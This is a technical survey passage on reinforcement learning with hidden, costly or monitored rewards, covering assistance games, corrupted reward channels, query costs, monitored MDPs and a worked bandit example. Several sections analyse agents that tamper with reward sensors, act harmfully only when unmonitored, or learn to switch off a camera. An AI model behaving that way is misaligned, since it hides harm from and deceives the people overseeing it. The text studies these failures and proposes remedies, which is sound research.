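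On 271 classification datasets, where the feedback contained both the action and the reward, the original method chose the right label 16% of the time and the new one 36%. Always giving the same answer would have scored 25%, and a learner that knew which part of the feedback was the reward scored 58%. On the 83 largest datasets, the new method reached 50%. Xie and colleagues also simulated brain scans of a person who thinks of one of three digits and then sees the agent's guess. The original method did no better than chance, while the new one was right 89% of the time with 1% noise and 64% with 10% noise.

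People also differ in how they show pleasure. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, let the feedback depend on the context, which includes who the person is, but not on the action once the context and reward are fixed. Their learner first acts at random and then learns to guess from the reaction which action it took. Write $f(x,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ succeeds in context $x$. Then

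$$\Pr[a \mid x, y] = \begin{cases} f(x,a) \,/\, \sum_{a'} f(x,a') & \text{after a success,} \\ (1 - f(x,a)) \,/\, \left(K - \sum_{a'} f(x,a')\right) & \text{after a failure.} \end{cases}$$

If an owner likes exactly one of ten dishes, a pleased reaction identifies the dish with certainty, while a displeased one leaves the other nine equally likely. The robot can therefore treat whichever reaction identifies the dish as success, even if the owner scowls when pleased. This works only if success is rare, because with an owner who liked nine of the ten dishes, the robot would mistake failure for success.

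Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extended the method from single decisions to tasks with several steps, where the reward and the feedback come only at the end. Over $T$ episodes, their algorithm's total shortfall against the best policy grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. The extra steps create a new difficulty when every action in a final state is equally likely to succeed, for instance when a conversation has gone so badly that any answer will be poor. The learner cannot infer from feedback how likely success is in such a state, so it cannot decide whether to avoid it. The designer has to supply the value, such as 0 for an "I don't know".

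| What the feedback may depend on | What the learner must know to tell success from failure |
|---|---|
| Reward only | Random actions fail often enough |
| Reward and action | For each action, a baseline policy known to succeed clearly less, or clearly more, than half the time when it takes that action |
| Reward and context | In every context, the $K$ success probabilities add up to less than $K/2$ and at least one is high enough |
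| Reward, context and final state of a task with several steps | The same for final states where the action matters, and the exact success probability for those where it doesn't |

An outer loop with the true reward would provide the knowledge in the right-hand column. An agent trained in sensor-equipped kitchens does not have to assume that random dinners fail, because it has already learned from the training reward which expression goes with success. But if expressions differ between households, the agent has to work out what each owner's expressions mean during the trial, and it then faces a version of the same problem.

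### A person's behaviour as the signal

So far the surrogate has been a reaction that follows a fixed rule, but a person who knows what they want can also choose actions that inform the robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a human and a robot with one shared reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Only the human sees the parameter $\theta$, which stands for the human's preferences, and the robot receives the shared reward without observing it. Both players know the distribution $\theta$ is drawn from and see each other's actions.

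Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$. There is an optimal pair in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the state and its belief about $\theta$. When the robot later acts alone and can learn nothing more about $\theta$, it should maximise the average reward function under that belief.

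In their example, the human and the robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then infer that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 4.1.

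In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth as much as 51 items of each kind. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, so the same action supports a different conclusion about $\theta$ in each case. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the robot's belief update depends on the human's entire policy, because that policy determines how probable each action is under each $\theta$.

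A robot with a wrong model of the human will therefore misread the signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be in a navigation task. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the demonstrations. One that expected perfect behaviour could not distinguish between the many preferences that led to the same path. The robot did best when it assumed that the human was somewhat noisy. A meta-trained robot gets this assumption from the people or simulated people in its training tasks. Such training now extends far beyond toy problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals.

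### When the displayed reward may be wrong

An observed reward that can be wrong is only a surrogate for the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In the paper's formal model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent sees $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$, where the unknown function $C_s$ describes the corruption in that state.

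Everitt and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can do well in the worst case. They pair each world with a mirror image, in which the true reward is $1 - \dot R(s)$ and the corruption function maps a true reward $x$ to $C_s(1-x)$. The two reversals cancel, so the agent sees the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so it can do better in one only by doing worse in the other. Every agent's worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half of the largest shortfall possible. The robot cannot tell from the rewards it sees whether the reading for the shower or the one for baking cakes is wrong.

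Everitt and colleagues also show that limiting the corruption is not enough to protect an agent from faulty readings, even if it is a Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward and treats the displayed reward only as evidence. This agent can settle permanently in the worst state even when at most two states have wrong readings and most states are good. It cannot find out which readings are wrong, so it prefers the reading that best indicates a high true reward, and in some possible world the state with that reading is the bad one. This is a worst-case result, and the agent's policy still has the highest average return if its prior matches how often each fault occurs.

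In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so nothing contradicts the inflated reading. The remedy is to let the agent also observe a state's reward from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. A person's actions, stories about what people value and occasional careful evaluations by a supervisor all provide such feedback.

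Suppose that at most $q$ states distort what the agent observes there. The agent can then learn a state's true reward if it can observe that state from one state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ different states, in which case it takes a majority vote. For example, if at most one room distorts readings, readings from three rooms are enough to determine the true reward for standing in the shower. The vote works because a faulty sensor in one room does not affect readings in the others. It would not help against a supervisor who misjudges showers everywhere, since all the readings would share the same error.

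The impossibility result also does not apply when the outer loop uses the true reward, because the agent can learn during training how the displayed reward relates to the true one. This holds only for the kinds of corruption that occurred in training.

### How an agent trained on hidden reward should behave

The theory predicts that an agent that never sees its reward, but was trained by an outer loop that always did, will interpret the surrogate according to the training distribution. If nearly all owners in the training kitchens smiled when pleased, the robot will treat a smile as success from the first evening in a new home, and training gives it no incentive to check whether that is true of the new owner.

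Suppose that half of the owners in training smiled when pleased and the other half smiled mainly when displeased, with the percentages reversed. A single smile after a spicy dinner is then equally likely whether or not the owner loves spice, and the robot's belief that the owner does stays at 0.75. But if every owner hates burnt toast, the robot can serve some and watch. If the owner doesn't smile, the probability is 0.89 that they are the kind who smiles when pleased, and a smile after the next spicy dinner then raises the belief that they love spice to 0.83. The toast plays the same role as the bad baseline policy in interaction-grounded learning: it shows what the signal looks like after a failure. It also uses up a dinner, so the outer loop should reinforce serving it only if the trial is long enough for the information to make up for that loss. The theory therefore predicts that agents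 will deliberately test the signal, but only if their training made such tests worthwhile.

If an agent's observations carry no information about its task, its belief about the reward stays at the prior and it should play the strategy that is best on average, which may not be the best one for most tasks. In the paperclip game, a robot that cannot see the human's choice should make 50 of each item, which is always worth 50, because making 90 of one kind averages 45. But for eight-ninths of the values of $\theta$, 90 of the right kind would be worth more than 50 of each. A robot that knew $\theta$ would average about 67.8, so the missing information lowers the average by about 17.8.

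A surrogate whose meaning has changed can be worse than no surrogate. The robot that learned to read smiles from ordinary owners would be misled in homes where people smile mainly when displeased. An owner there who dislikes spice will smile after about 14 of 20 spicy dinners. After seeing 14 smiles and 6 frowns, the robot raises its belief that this owner loves spice from 0.75 to 0.99. If the owner does love spice, smiles are rare and the belief falls towards zero.

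Suppose also that a mild dinner earns 0.5 on average in every home. Over a long trial, the robot gives up spicy food where people love it and often keeps serving it where they don't, so it averages less than 0.5 per dinner. A robot that ignored faces and always served spicy food would average 0.675. More evidence does not correct the mistake, because the robot applies the same outdated reading to every new smile. If no owner of this kind appeared in training, the reversed reading has zero probability under the robot's prior, and no number of dinners can raise it.

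## The theory of adaptation when reward is costly or only sometimes shown

An agent with a misleading surrogate signal would do better to check the actual reward. In some settings it can do so only if it accepts a penalty, takes the right steps first, or acts while someone is watching. It has to decide when seeing the reward is worth the trouble.

### The price of seeing a reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial of two treatments. The treatments are cheap, but doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient's result. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments looks tiny. At some point another evaluation isn't worth £5,000. An ordinary bandit problem doesn't include this cost, because the agent sees the payout of every pull for free.

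Active reinforcement learning, as Krueger and colleagues define it, includes the price. In a bandit problem with $n$ rounds, the agent tries to minimise its expected regret,

$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\mu^* - r_t + c\,q_t\right)\right],$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best arm and, as before, $c$ is the query cost and $q_t$ is 1 when the agent asks. Regret compares the agent with someone who knew the best arm from the start and never had to ask. Unseen rewards still count, so a bad arm costs just as much when the agent doesn't look. The agent sees a reward immediately or never, and can only ask about its current action.

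Schulze and Evans show how to fit this problem into the Bayes-adaptive framework. The agent now chooses both an action $a$ and whether to ask, $q$:

$$V_t(s,b) = \max_{a,\,q} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{M \sim b}\left[R_M(s,a)\right] - c\,q + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(s', b'_q)\right] \right\}.$$

If the agent asks for the reward, it uses the transition and the reward to update its belief to $b'_1$. If it doesn't ask, it uses only the transition, and the updated belief is $b'_0$. Asking is worthwhile when it raises the expected value of the remaining steps by more than $c$.

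For example, suppose the robot chef believes with probability 0.75 that a household loves spicy food. A spicy dinner then earns 0.675 on average, and a mild one earns 0.5. If the robot asks for the score of one spicy dinner and the score is 0, its belief falls to 0.46. Another spicy dinner still earns 0.53 on average, so a single score has no value to the robot, because it would serve spicy food whatever the score was.

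Asking for two scores can be worthwhile. If the first two dinners both score 0, which happens 15% of the time, the belief falls to 0.20 and the robot should switch to mild food. The chance to switch adds about 0.0155 to the expected score of each later dinner. The robot asks about the second dinner only if the first scored 0, so it requests 1.325 scores on average. At a query cost of 0.1, this plan is worthwhile if at least nine more dinners follow.

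A robot that judged the value of each question separately would never ask. Krueger and colleagues describe this as a general problem with greedy strategies, which stop asking too early because one more observation rarely changes which arm looks best. Their rule of thumb estimates how many questions in a row it would take to change which arm looks best to the agent. The agent asks only if the total cost of those questions is below some multiple of what it expects to lose by committing to the current best arm.

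An exact solution is possible in principle. When each arm's reward is either 0 or 1, the number of belief states grows roughly as $n^{2K}$ for $K$ arms and $n$ rounds. With six arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about $10^{48}$ states, so in practice one has to approximate.

### Why the agent should ask first and then stop

Krueger and colleagues point out that in these bandit problems, an agent following the best strategy asks to see its reward for some number of rounds and then never asks again. The agent learns nothing from a round in which it doesn't ask, and it has fewer rounds left in which to use an answer, so asking can't become worthwhile later if it wasn't worthwhile in that round.

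Swapping two rounds also shows this. Suppose the robot plans to cook on Monday without asking and to ask about Tuesday's dinner. It could instead serve Tuesday's dinner on Monday, ask about it then, and serve the dinner planned for Monday on Tuesday. The dinners and the payment are the same, but the robot has the answer a day earlier and may choose a better dinner on Tuesday.

The number of questions depends on the answers, so it isn't fixed in advance. The argument also requires that the payouts don't drift, the price stays the same and the agent can ask at any time. If the owner's tastes changed every spring, the robot might have to start asking again.

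Optimism and Thompson sampling are two of the most successful ideas about exploration, but neither helps an agent decide when to ask to see a reward. An optimistic agent assumes that uncertain rewards are as high as its data plausibly allow, then does whatever would be best if that were true. In Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, the agent draws one possible world at random from its belief and does whatever would be best in that world. As Schulze and Evans explain, both kinds of agent plan as if they knew the rewards, so they have no reason to accept a penalty to see them.

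Over-optimism about an arm doesn't matter in an ordinary bandit problem, because pulling the arm reveals its payout, which corrects the mistake. If the agent has to ask to see the payout and never does, it can keep pulling a bad arm forever.

Q-learning fails for a similar reason. Asking about an action doesn't change the reward or the next state, so the estimated value of acting and asking is always $c$ lower than the value of acting alone, and the learner learns not to ask. This objection doesn't apply to a meta-trained network with a memory, because its later actions depend on a history that includes the answer, and the outer loop counts the reward those actions earn.

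### Some rewards are not worth asking about

When actions also change the state, the agent has to decide in which states to query the reward. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting position in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game. Its reward adds the same amount to every policy's return, so knowing it can't help the agent choose between policies.

Schulze and Evans illustrate the point with two small environments in which the agent has a choice of action in only one state, the fork. In Late Fork, the agent walks along a corridor and reaches the fork at the end. It should query only the rewards of the two actions there, because it has to walk the corridor whatever the rewards along it are. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and each option leads down a different corridor. The agent should query the rewards everywhere, because all of them affect which corridor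 is better.

This reasoning treats the rewards in different states as unrelated. If they are related, a reward that the agent can't avoid may still be worth seeing. For example, the robot has to lay the table whatever it cooks. If fussy owners score table-laying strictly and also dislike spice, the robot can take a low score as a sign to cook something mild. Meta-training can teach an agent such connections when they are common in the training tasks.

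The agent can also learn how the environment works without querying any rewards, because it sees every state. Krueger and colleagues note that the agent sometimes does best to explore the layout before querying any rewards, so that it can tell which ones matter. In a bandit problem, an agent that doesn't intend to query the reward has no reason to pull an arm with a lower estimated reward.

### How much harder the problem becomes

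Active bandit problems are a type of partial monitoring problem, in which the agent's feedback need not reveal the reward for its action. With $K$ arms, the agent has $2K$ options, because it can pull each arm with or without asking to see the reward. It sees the reward if it asks and a blank if it doesn't. Krueger and colleagues cite a classification that sorts problems with two possible outcomes into four levels of difficulty by how fast worst-case regret grows.

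| Class | Worst-case regret grows as | After a million rounds, ignoring constants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | The agent already knows which arm is best |
| Easy | $n^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | An ordinary bandit |
| Hard | $n^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | A bandit with a query cost |
| Hopeless | $n$ | 1,000,000 | No arm ever shows its payout |

A short calculation explains the exponents. An agent needs about $1/\Delta^2$ observations to tell which of two arms is better when their average payouts differ by $\Delta$. If it never finds out, it may lose $\Delta$ in every round, or $n\Delta$ over $n$ rounds.

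In an ordinary bandit, pulling the worse arm adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so each observation adds at most $\Delta$. Identifying the better arm takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations and therefore adds about $1/\Delta$. Failing to identify it adds about $n\Delta$ over $n$ pulls. The worst case is the gap at which these two amounts are equal, $\Delta = n^{-1/2}$, where the regret is about $n^{1/2}$.

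With a query cost, each observation costs $c$ no matter how small the gap $\Delta$ is. Telling the arms apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations, which cost about $c/\Delta^2$ in total. Setting this equal to $n\Delta$, the regret from always playing the worse arm, gives $\Delta = (c/n)^{1/3}$ and a regret of about $c^{1/3} n^{2/3}$. In an ordinary bandit, each comparison adds little regret when the gap is small, but a query cost removes this advantage.

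The regret per round still shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the agent learns. These rates are for the worst-case gap between arms at each $n$. A meta-trained agent has a fixed trial length and maximises its average return over the training tasks, so it loses much less if those tasks rarely contain arms this close.

### Separating the environment from the monitor

Penalizing an agent for each question is a simple way to limit what it sees, but in a real kitchen the robot might have to charge a camera or wait for the owner to come home before it can see a reward. Parisi and colleagues describe such cases with a monitored Markov decision process, which consists of an environment and a monitor. The environment has the usual states $s^e$, actions $a^e$ and rewards $r^e$, and the monitor has its own states $s^m$, actions $a^m$ and rewards $r^m$.

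For the robot, the environment state might be where the food and dishes are, and the monitor state whether the camera is on. At each step the robot takes a joint action $(a^e, a^m)$, such as stirring the soup and asking for a score. In place of the environment reward, it receives a proxy reward,

$$\hat r^e_t \sim \mathcal{M}(r^e_t, s^m_t, a^m_t),$$

which is either a number or ⊥, the symbol for a reward that the monitor didn't show. The robot's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of $r^e_t + r^m_t$, although it sees only $\hat r^e_t$ and $r^m_t$.

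The query cost is the special case in which the monitor has one state and two actions, "ask" and "don't ask", and asking gives a monitor reward of $-c$. In general, there may be no action for asking, a request may fail, and the proxy reward may differ from the true one. The next monitor state can also depend on what the robot does in the environment, for example if it bumps into the camera's switch.

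The monitor never changes the environment reward, so a spill lowers that reward even when the owner is out. Parisi and colleagues considered an alternative in which the robot gets a delayed penalty when the owner comes home to a wet floor. But the robot would never get the penalty if the water dried first, or if it learned to spill the water where the owner won't look.

### The three-state example

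Parisi and colleagues show with a small example that reading ⊥ as zero can lead an agent to a suboptimal policy. The agent moves between three states, A, B and C, with B in the middle. It can ask for monitoring on any move without losing reward. If it asks, it sees the true reward of the move, and otherwise it sees ⊥. The best policy, for a discount factor close enough to 1, is to move back and forth between B and C for a total reward of 0. An agent that reads ⊥ as zero instead moves between A and B, which appears to earn 2.

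The totals come out this way if, for example, moving from B to A costs 3, moving back earns 2, and moves between B and C earn nothing. Each round trip to A then loses 1:

| Move | True reward | What the agent chooses | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | −3 | Not to ask | 0 |
| A to B | +2 | To ask | +2 |
| Round trip | −1 | | +2 |

The agent has learned to do harm when nobody is watching and to ask to be watched when it does well. Choosing another number for ⊥ doesn't solve the problem, because the agent will then hide rewards below that number and reveal those above it.

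An inaccurate monitor can also mislead the agent. If the monitor clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a common practice in reinforcement learning, the round trip to A appears to earn $-1 + 1 = 0$, so visiting A looks as good as visiting C.

The remedy is to estimate rewards from the environment state and action alone. Parisi and colleagues' learner averages the rewards it has seen for each such pair, $\hat R(s^e, a^e)$, and uses this average at every step, including those where it sees ⊥. After asking about the move from B to A once, it records a reward of −3 for that move and applies it whether or not it asks again. The estimate doesn't depend on the monitor, so the learner gains nothing by leaving the reward unseen.

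### When an agent can learn the best policy

Parisi and colleagues prove that this learner finds an optimal policy in any finite problem that meets three conditions. The agent must be able to reach every joint state from every other. It must be able to see the reward of every environment action in every environment state at least some of the time. The monitor must be truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or ⊥. The learner must also keep exploring, and its learning rate must shrink in the standard way.

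These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Parisi and colleagues call two problems indistinguishable if every policy produces the same observations with the same probabilities in both. A problem is solvable exactly when at least one policy is optimal in every problem indistinguishable from it.

For example, suppose a robot always has to cross the hallway to reach the kitchen and never sees the reward for crossing. It can't learn that reward, but the same policy is best whatever the reward is, so the problem is solvable. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* calls a problem unsolvable if any of its rewards can never be observed, which is too strict by this definition. The description is right when the hidden reward affects which policy is best.

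A hopeless problem is the other extreme. The agent can't distinguish it from any other problem with the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards, so it can only maximise the monitor's rewards. This happens, for example, if the monitor always shows ⊥. "Hopeless" has a broader meaning in the classification by regret, where the worst-case regret grows in proportion to $n$ if even one arm that might be the best never shows its payout.

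Many problems lie in between. If one cell of a grid never shows its reward, the agent can't know whether to walk through it, but it can still learn to reach a goal elsewhere. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the agent should then choose the policy with the best worst case,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{m'} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r^e_t + r^m_t\right) \,\Big|\, \pi, m'\right],$$

where $m'$ ranges over all the problems the agent can't distinguish from the real one. This policy is called minimax-optimal. In practice, it means assuming that a reward nobody can ever see is the lowest possible.

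*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* illustrates minimax-optimal behavior with an agent that can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it can never see, either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The minimax-optimal agent takes the gold, even if the chest is there.

### A guarantee for rewards that stay hidden

An agent can't tell at first whether a reward is permanently hidden or just hard to see. If it is optimistic about rewards it has never seen, it will keep trying to see some that it never can, but if it is pessimistic, it may give up on some that it could have seen with more patience.

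The algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* alternates between two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, it assumes the worst about every reward it has never seen and tries to earn a high return. In "observe" episodes, it ignores the return and goes where it might see a reward for the first time. To choose where to go, it calculates how likely it could still be that an action will reveal its reward. After $N$ failed attempts, the upper limit on that probability is

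$$1 - e^{-\beta/N},$$

where $\beta$ sets how cautious the agent is about giving up. With $\beta = 3$, the limit is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred.

With suitable settings, the algorithm is nearly minimax-optimal at all but a limited number of steps. More precisely, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the value of its policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal value on all but about

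$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}$$

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of joint states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest probability, above zero, with which the monitor reveals a reward.

If the monitor reveals a reward on only one attempt in twenty, the agent needs about twenty times as many attempts to see it the same number of times, and the bound grows by the same factor. A matching argument for bandit problems shows that no algorithm can substantially improve this dependence on $\rho$. The guarantee also covers problems in which some rewards stay hidden forever, but it only ensures that the agent will do about as well as possible in the worst case, so the agent may not find the treasure chest.

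### What a meta-trained agent should do

None of these learners has an outer loop. Parisi and colleagues mention agents that train in a monitored environment and then act in an unmonitored one as a direction for future work, and relate it to meta-RL. To derive predictions, we can add the outer loop described earlier, which trains on many monitored problems and always uses the true rewards:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r^e_t + r^m_t\right)\right].$$

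Some problems that a single learner can't solve then become easy. Parisi and colleagues imagine a robot that never gets feedback while watering plants but sometimes does while washing dishes. A single learner has to generalise from the dishes to learn that it shouldn't spill water on the plants' side of the room. A meta-trained robot doesn't need that feedback if spilling was bad in every training home, because the outer loop penalised every spill and so trained the robot to avoid spilling.

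A meta-trained agent should also weigh hidden rewards by how often they occurred in training. Suppose the treasure chest is worth 1, the gold bars 0.1 and a snake −10, as in the test environments of *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. If going left leads to either the chest or a snake, it is better on average than taking the gold when the chance of a chest is above 92%. If 95% of the training tasks had a chest on the left, the trained agent should go left without seeing the reward, whereas the minimax-optimal agent would not.

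The agent should seek information about rewards early in the trial, when it has the most steps left to use it. In the dinner example, the agent should ask about the first two dinners if the trial has at least eleven, and otherwise not ask at all. If the monitor works only some of the time, the agent should experiment while it is working. A robot whose owner is home only on Mondays should try unfamiliar dishes on Mondays and serve the best dish it knows on the other days.

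Even when the agent should ask about reward early, it may first have to find the camera or learn which rewards matter. Training may also fail to find this strategy, because asking helps only if the agent then uses the answers, and it can learn to use the answers only if it asks. Schulze and Evans found a similar circular problem in a planning algorithm, where simulated queries looked useless because the simulated agent ignored what it learned.

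When the monitor is off, the agent should still use what it learned while the monitor was on. If two spicy dinners score 0 while the owner is home, the robot should also serve mild food when the owner is out. In the three-state example, an agent that has once seen the penalty for moving to A should avoid that move from then on. Outer-loop training produces this behavior because a move lowers the training return by the same amount whether or not the agent sees its reward.

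A hidden reward should not change the agent's belief about the task if the monitor's choice to show or hide a reward doesn't depend on the reward's size. The agent updates its belief from the proxy reward in the same way as from a surrogate signal such as a smile. If the monitor hides every reward with the same probability, a hidden reward (⊥) is equally likely in every task and so gives no evidence about which task it is. This is the case with a query cost, where the agent itself decides whether to look.

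Otherwise, ⊥ is evidence about the reward. One monitor in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* always shows rewards of zero but hides half of the others. If dinners earn either 0 or 1, ⊥ after a spicy dinner proves that it earned 1, and the robot should raise its belief that the household loves spice from 0.75 to 0.89. The evidence is weaker if the owner complains after 60% of bad dinners and never comments on good ones. Silence after a spicy dinner should then raise the belief from 0.75 to only 0.82. A well-trained agent should draw such conclusions if monitors of this kind were common in training.

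### If unseen steps scored zero

These predictions depend on the outer loop counting the true reward of every step. Suppose it used only the rewards that the monitor showed:

$$J_0(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(o_t\, r^e_t + r^m_t\right)\right],$$

where $o_t$ is 1 if the agent saw the reward and 0 if it saw ⊥. A designer could create this objective by accident, because leaving the missing rewards out of the sum is the same as counting them as zero.

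Asking would then become a way to earn reward. With a query cost of 0.1, a spicy dinner with an expected reward of 0.675 would count for 0.575 if the robot asked about it and for nothing if it didn't. The robot would learn to ask about every dinner, including the last one of the trial, when the answer is no longer useful and asking only loses 0.1 under the true objective.

Harmful actions would count against the agent only when the monitor showed them. In the three-state example, training would favour the round trip to A, with monitoring turned off for the way there and on for the way back. If the agent could switch off a camera, it would learn to do so before any action with a large enough penalty. If it couldn't control the monitor, training would give it no direct reason to prefer one action over another while its rewards were hidden. Any good behaviour on those steps would have to carry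 over from steps that did count.

An agent trained on $J_0$ may have exactly the same beliefs as one trained on the true rewards. It might have seen on an earlier visit that moving to A gives a reward of −3, and still remember this, but move there anyway because the outer loop rewarded it for doing so. A single learner that reads ⊥ as zero is mistaken about the task, but an agent trained on $J_0$ can behave the same way without making that mistake. To tell the two trained agents apart, a researcher could show each one that an action is harmful and then check whether it takes that action when the monitor is off.

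Scoring missing rewards as zero does no harm in the special case where the monitor shows every reward with the same probability $\rho$, whatever the agent does, and has no rewards of its own. Then $J_0 = \rho J$, so the same policy is best under both objectives. The harm comes from differences in how likely the monitor is to show each reward, especially if the agent can control them.

If the designer knows the probability that the monitor will show the reward at each step, dividing each shown reward by that probability gives the true objective on average. A reward that had a 5% chance of being shown is then multiplied by 20, which makes the training signal noisy. This correction doesn't work for rewards that the monitor never shows, so the outer loop needs another source for those, such as sensors in the training kitchens.

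## One two-armed problem worked through under each setting

We can put numbers on these predictions using a small problem in which an agent has ten pulls on two arms, A and B. The good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the bad arm does so with probability 0.2. Otherwise the reward is 0. Each arm is equally likely to be the good one, and the good arm stays the same for the whole trial. The problem is an invented illustration, so its values are calculated rather than measured in experiments. Unless stated otherwise, the outer loop trains on the true rewards, and the versions differ only in what the agent sees during the trial.

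An agent that knew which arm was good would earn 8.0 on average. An agent that learns nothing earns 5.0, whatever mixture of pulls it chooses, so information can add at most 3.0.

### Either arm is equally informative

If the agent pulls A and sees a 1, the result favours A by 4 to 1, because it has probability 0.8 if A is good and 0.2 if B is good. A 0 from B has the same two probabilities, so it also favours A by 4 to 1. Kobzar and Kohn (2022), in *A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit*, make the general point that when two arms' success probabilities add up to 1, the player learns the same amount whichever arm it pulls.

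The agent therefore only has to keep one number, the lead $d$, which is the count of results that favour A minus the count that favour B. Its belief is

$$\Pr(\text{A is good} \mid h_t) = \frac{4^d}{1+4^d},$$

which is 0.80 for a lead of one, 0.94 for a lead of two and 0.985 for a lead of three.

The agent gives up no information by pulling the arm that looks better, so it should always follow the majority of the evidence and can pick either arm when the evidence is even. This is called the myopic strategy, because it treats every pull as the last. It isn't optimal in bandit problems generally. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem*, recount that Bradt and colleagues proved it optimal for arms like these, and that Feldman extended the proof to any two known payout distributions when the player doesn't know which arm has which.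 Chen and colleagues add that with arms that pay 0 or 1, the strategy also maximises the chance of at least $k$ wins, for every $k$. An agent that aimed to avoid a very bad trial would therefore make the same choices as one that aimed for the best average.

### Reward visible: 7.21

Let $P_t$ be the probability that the majority of the evidence is right after $t$ results, counting a tie as half right. The next pull then earns $0.2 + 0.6P_t$ on average.

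| Results seen so far | Chance that the majority is right | Expected reward of the next pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.896 | 0.738 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.942 | 0.765 |
| 7 or 8 | 0.967 | 0.780 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.788 |

The ten pulls add up to 7.21. The second result doesn't improve the next choice, because it can only confirm the first or cancel it, and the same is true of every even-numbered result. This will matter once the agent has to give up something to see a result.

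The rule "follow the majority" doesn't depend on how different the arms are. Kobzar and Kohn note that the player would gain nothing by learning the size of the gap between them, and they prove that the same rule is best in the worst case. Wang and colleagues trained networks on linked arms of this kind for 100 pulls per task. Networks trained on arms that gave reward with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.25 and 0.75, also did well on pairs drawn from the whole range. Networks trained on 0.4 and 0.6 transferred poorly. The optimal policy is the same in all these cases, so training on the hard pairs most likely didn't find it. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the difficulty of the training problem may be to blame.

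### Reward hidden behind a signal: 6.92, or 5.0

Now the agent cannot see the reward, but it sees a signal that matches the reward 90% of the time. Pulling the good arm gives a signal of 1 with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and pulling the bad arm does so with probability 0.26. These probabilities also add up to 1, so the agent should behave as before, using the signal in place of the reward. Each result now favours one arm by only about 2.8 to 1. The agent earns 6.92, which is 0.29 less than with visible reward. This loss is small because the rewards were already noisy.

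The value drops to 5.0 if the signal's meaning is equally likely to be reversed in each trial. The chance of seeing a 1 after pulling A is then:

| | A is good | B is good |
|---|---|---|
| Signal has its usual meaning | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Signal is reversed | 0.26 | 0.74 |

If the agent keeps seeing 1 after pulling A, it can become nearly certain that either A is good and the signal is normal, or B is good and the signal is reversed. It can't learn which from more pulls, so its belief that A is good stays at 0.5.

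Xie and colleagues' method for learning without any reward also fails here, because there are only two actions. Its objective multiplies a policy's advantage over random choice by the decoder's accuracy. This gives $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ when the policy picks the good arm and the decoder reads it correctly, and the same value, $(-0.3) \times (-0.8) = 0.24$, when the policy picks the bad arm and the decoder reads it backwards.

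A third arm that is known never to pay would break the tie. After pulling it once, the agent would be 90% sure what the signal means. That pull earns nothing, but following the signal for the other nine pulls brings the total to 5.82. Pulling the third arm three times first would lower the total to about 4.6.

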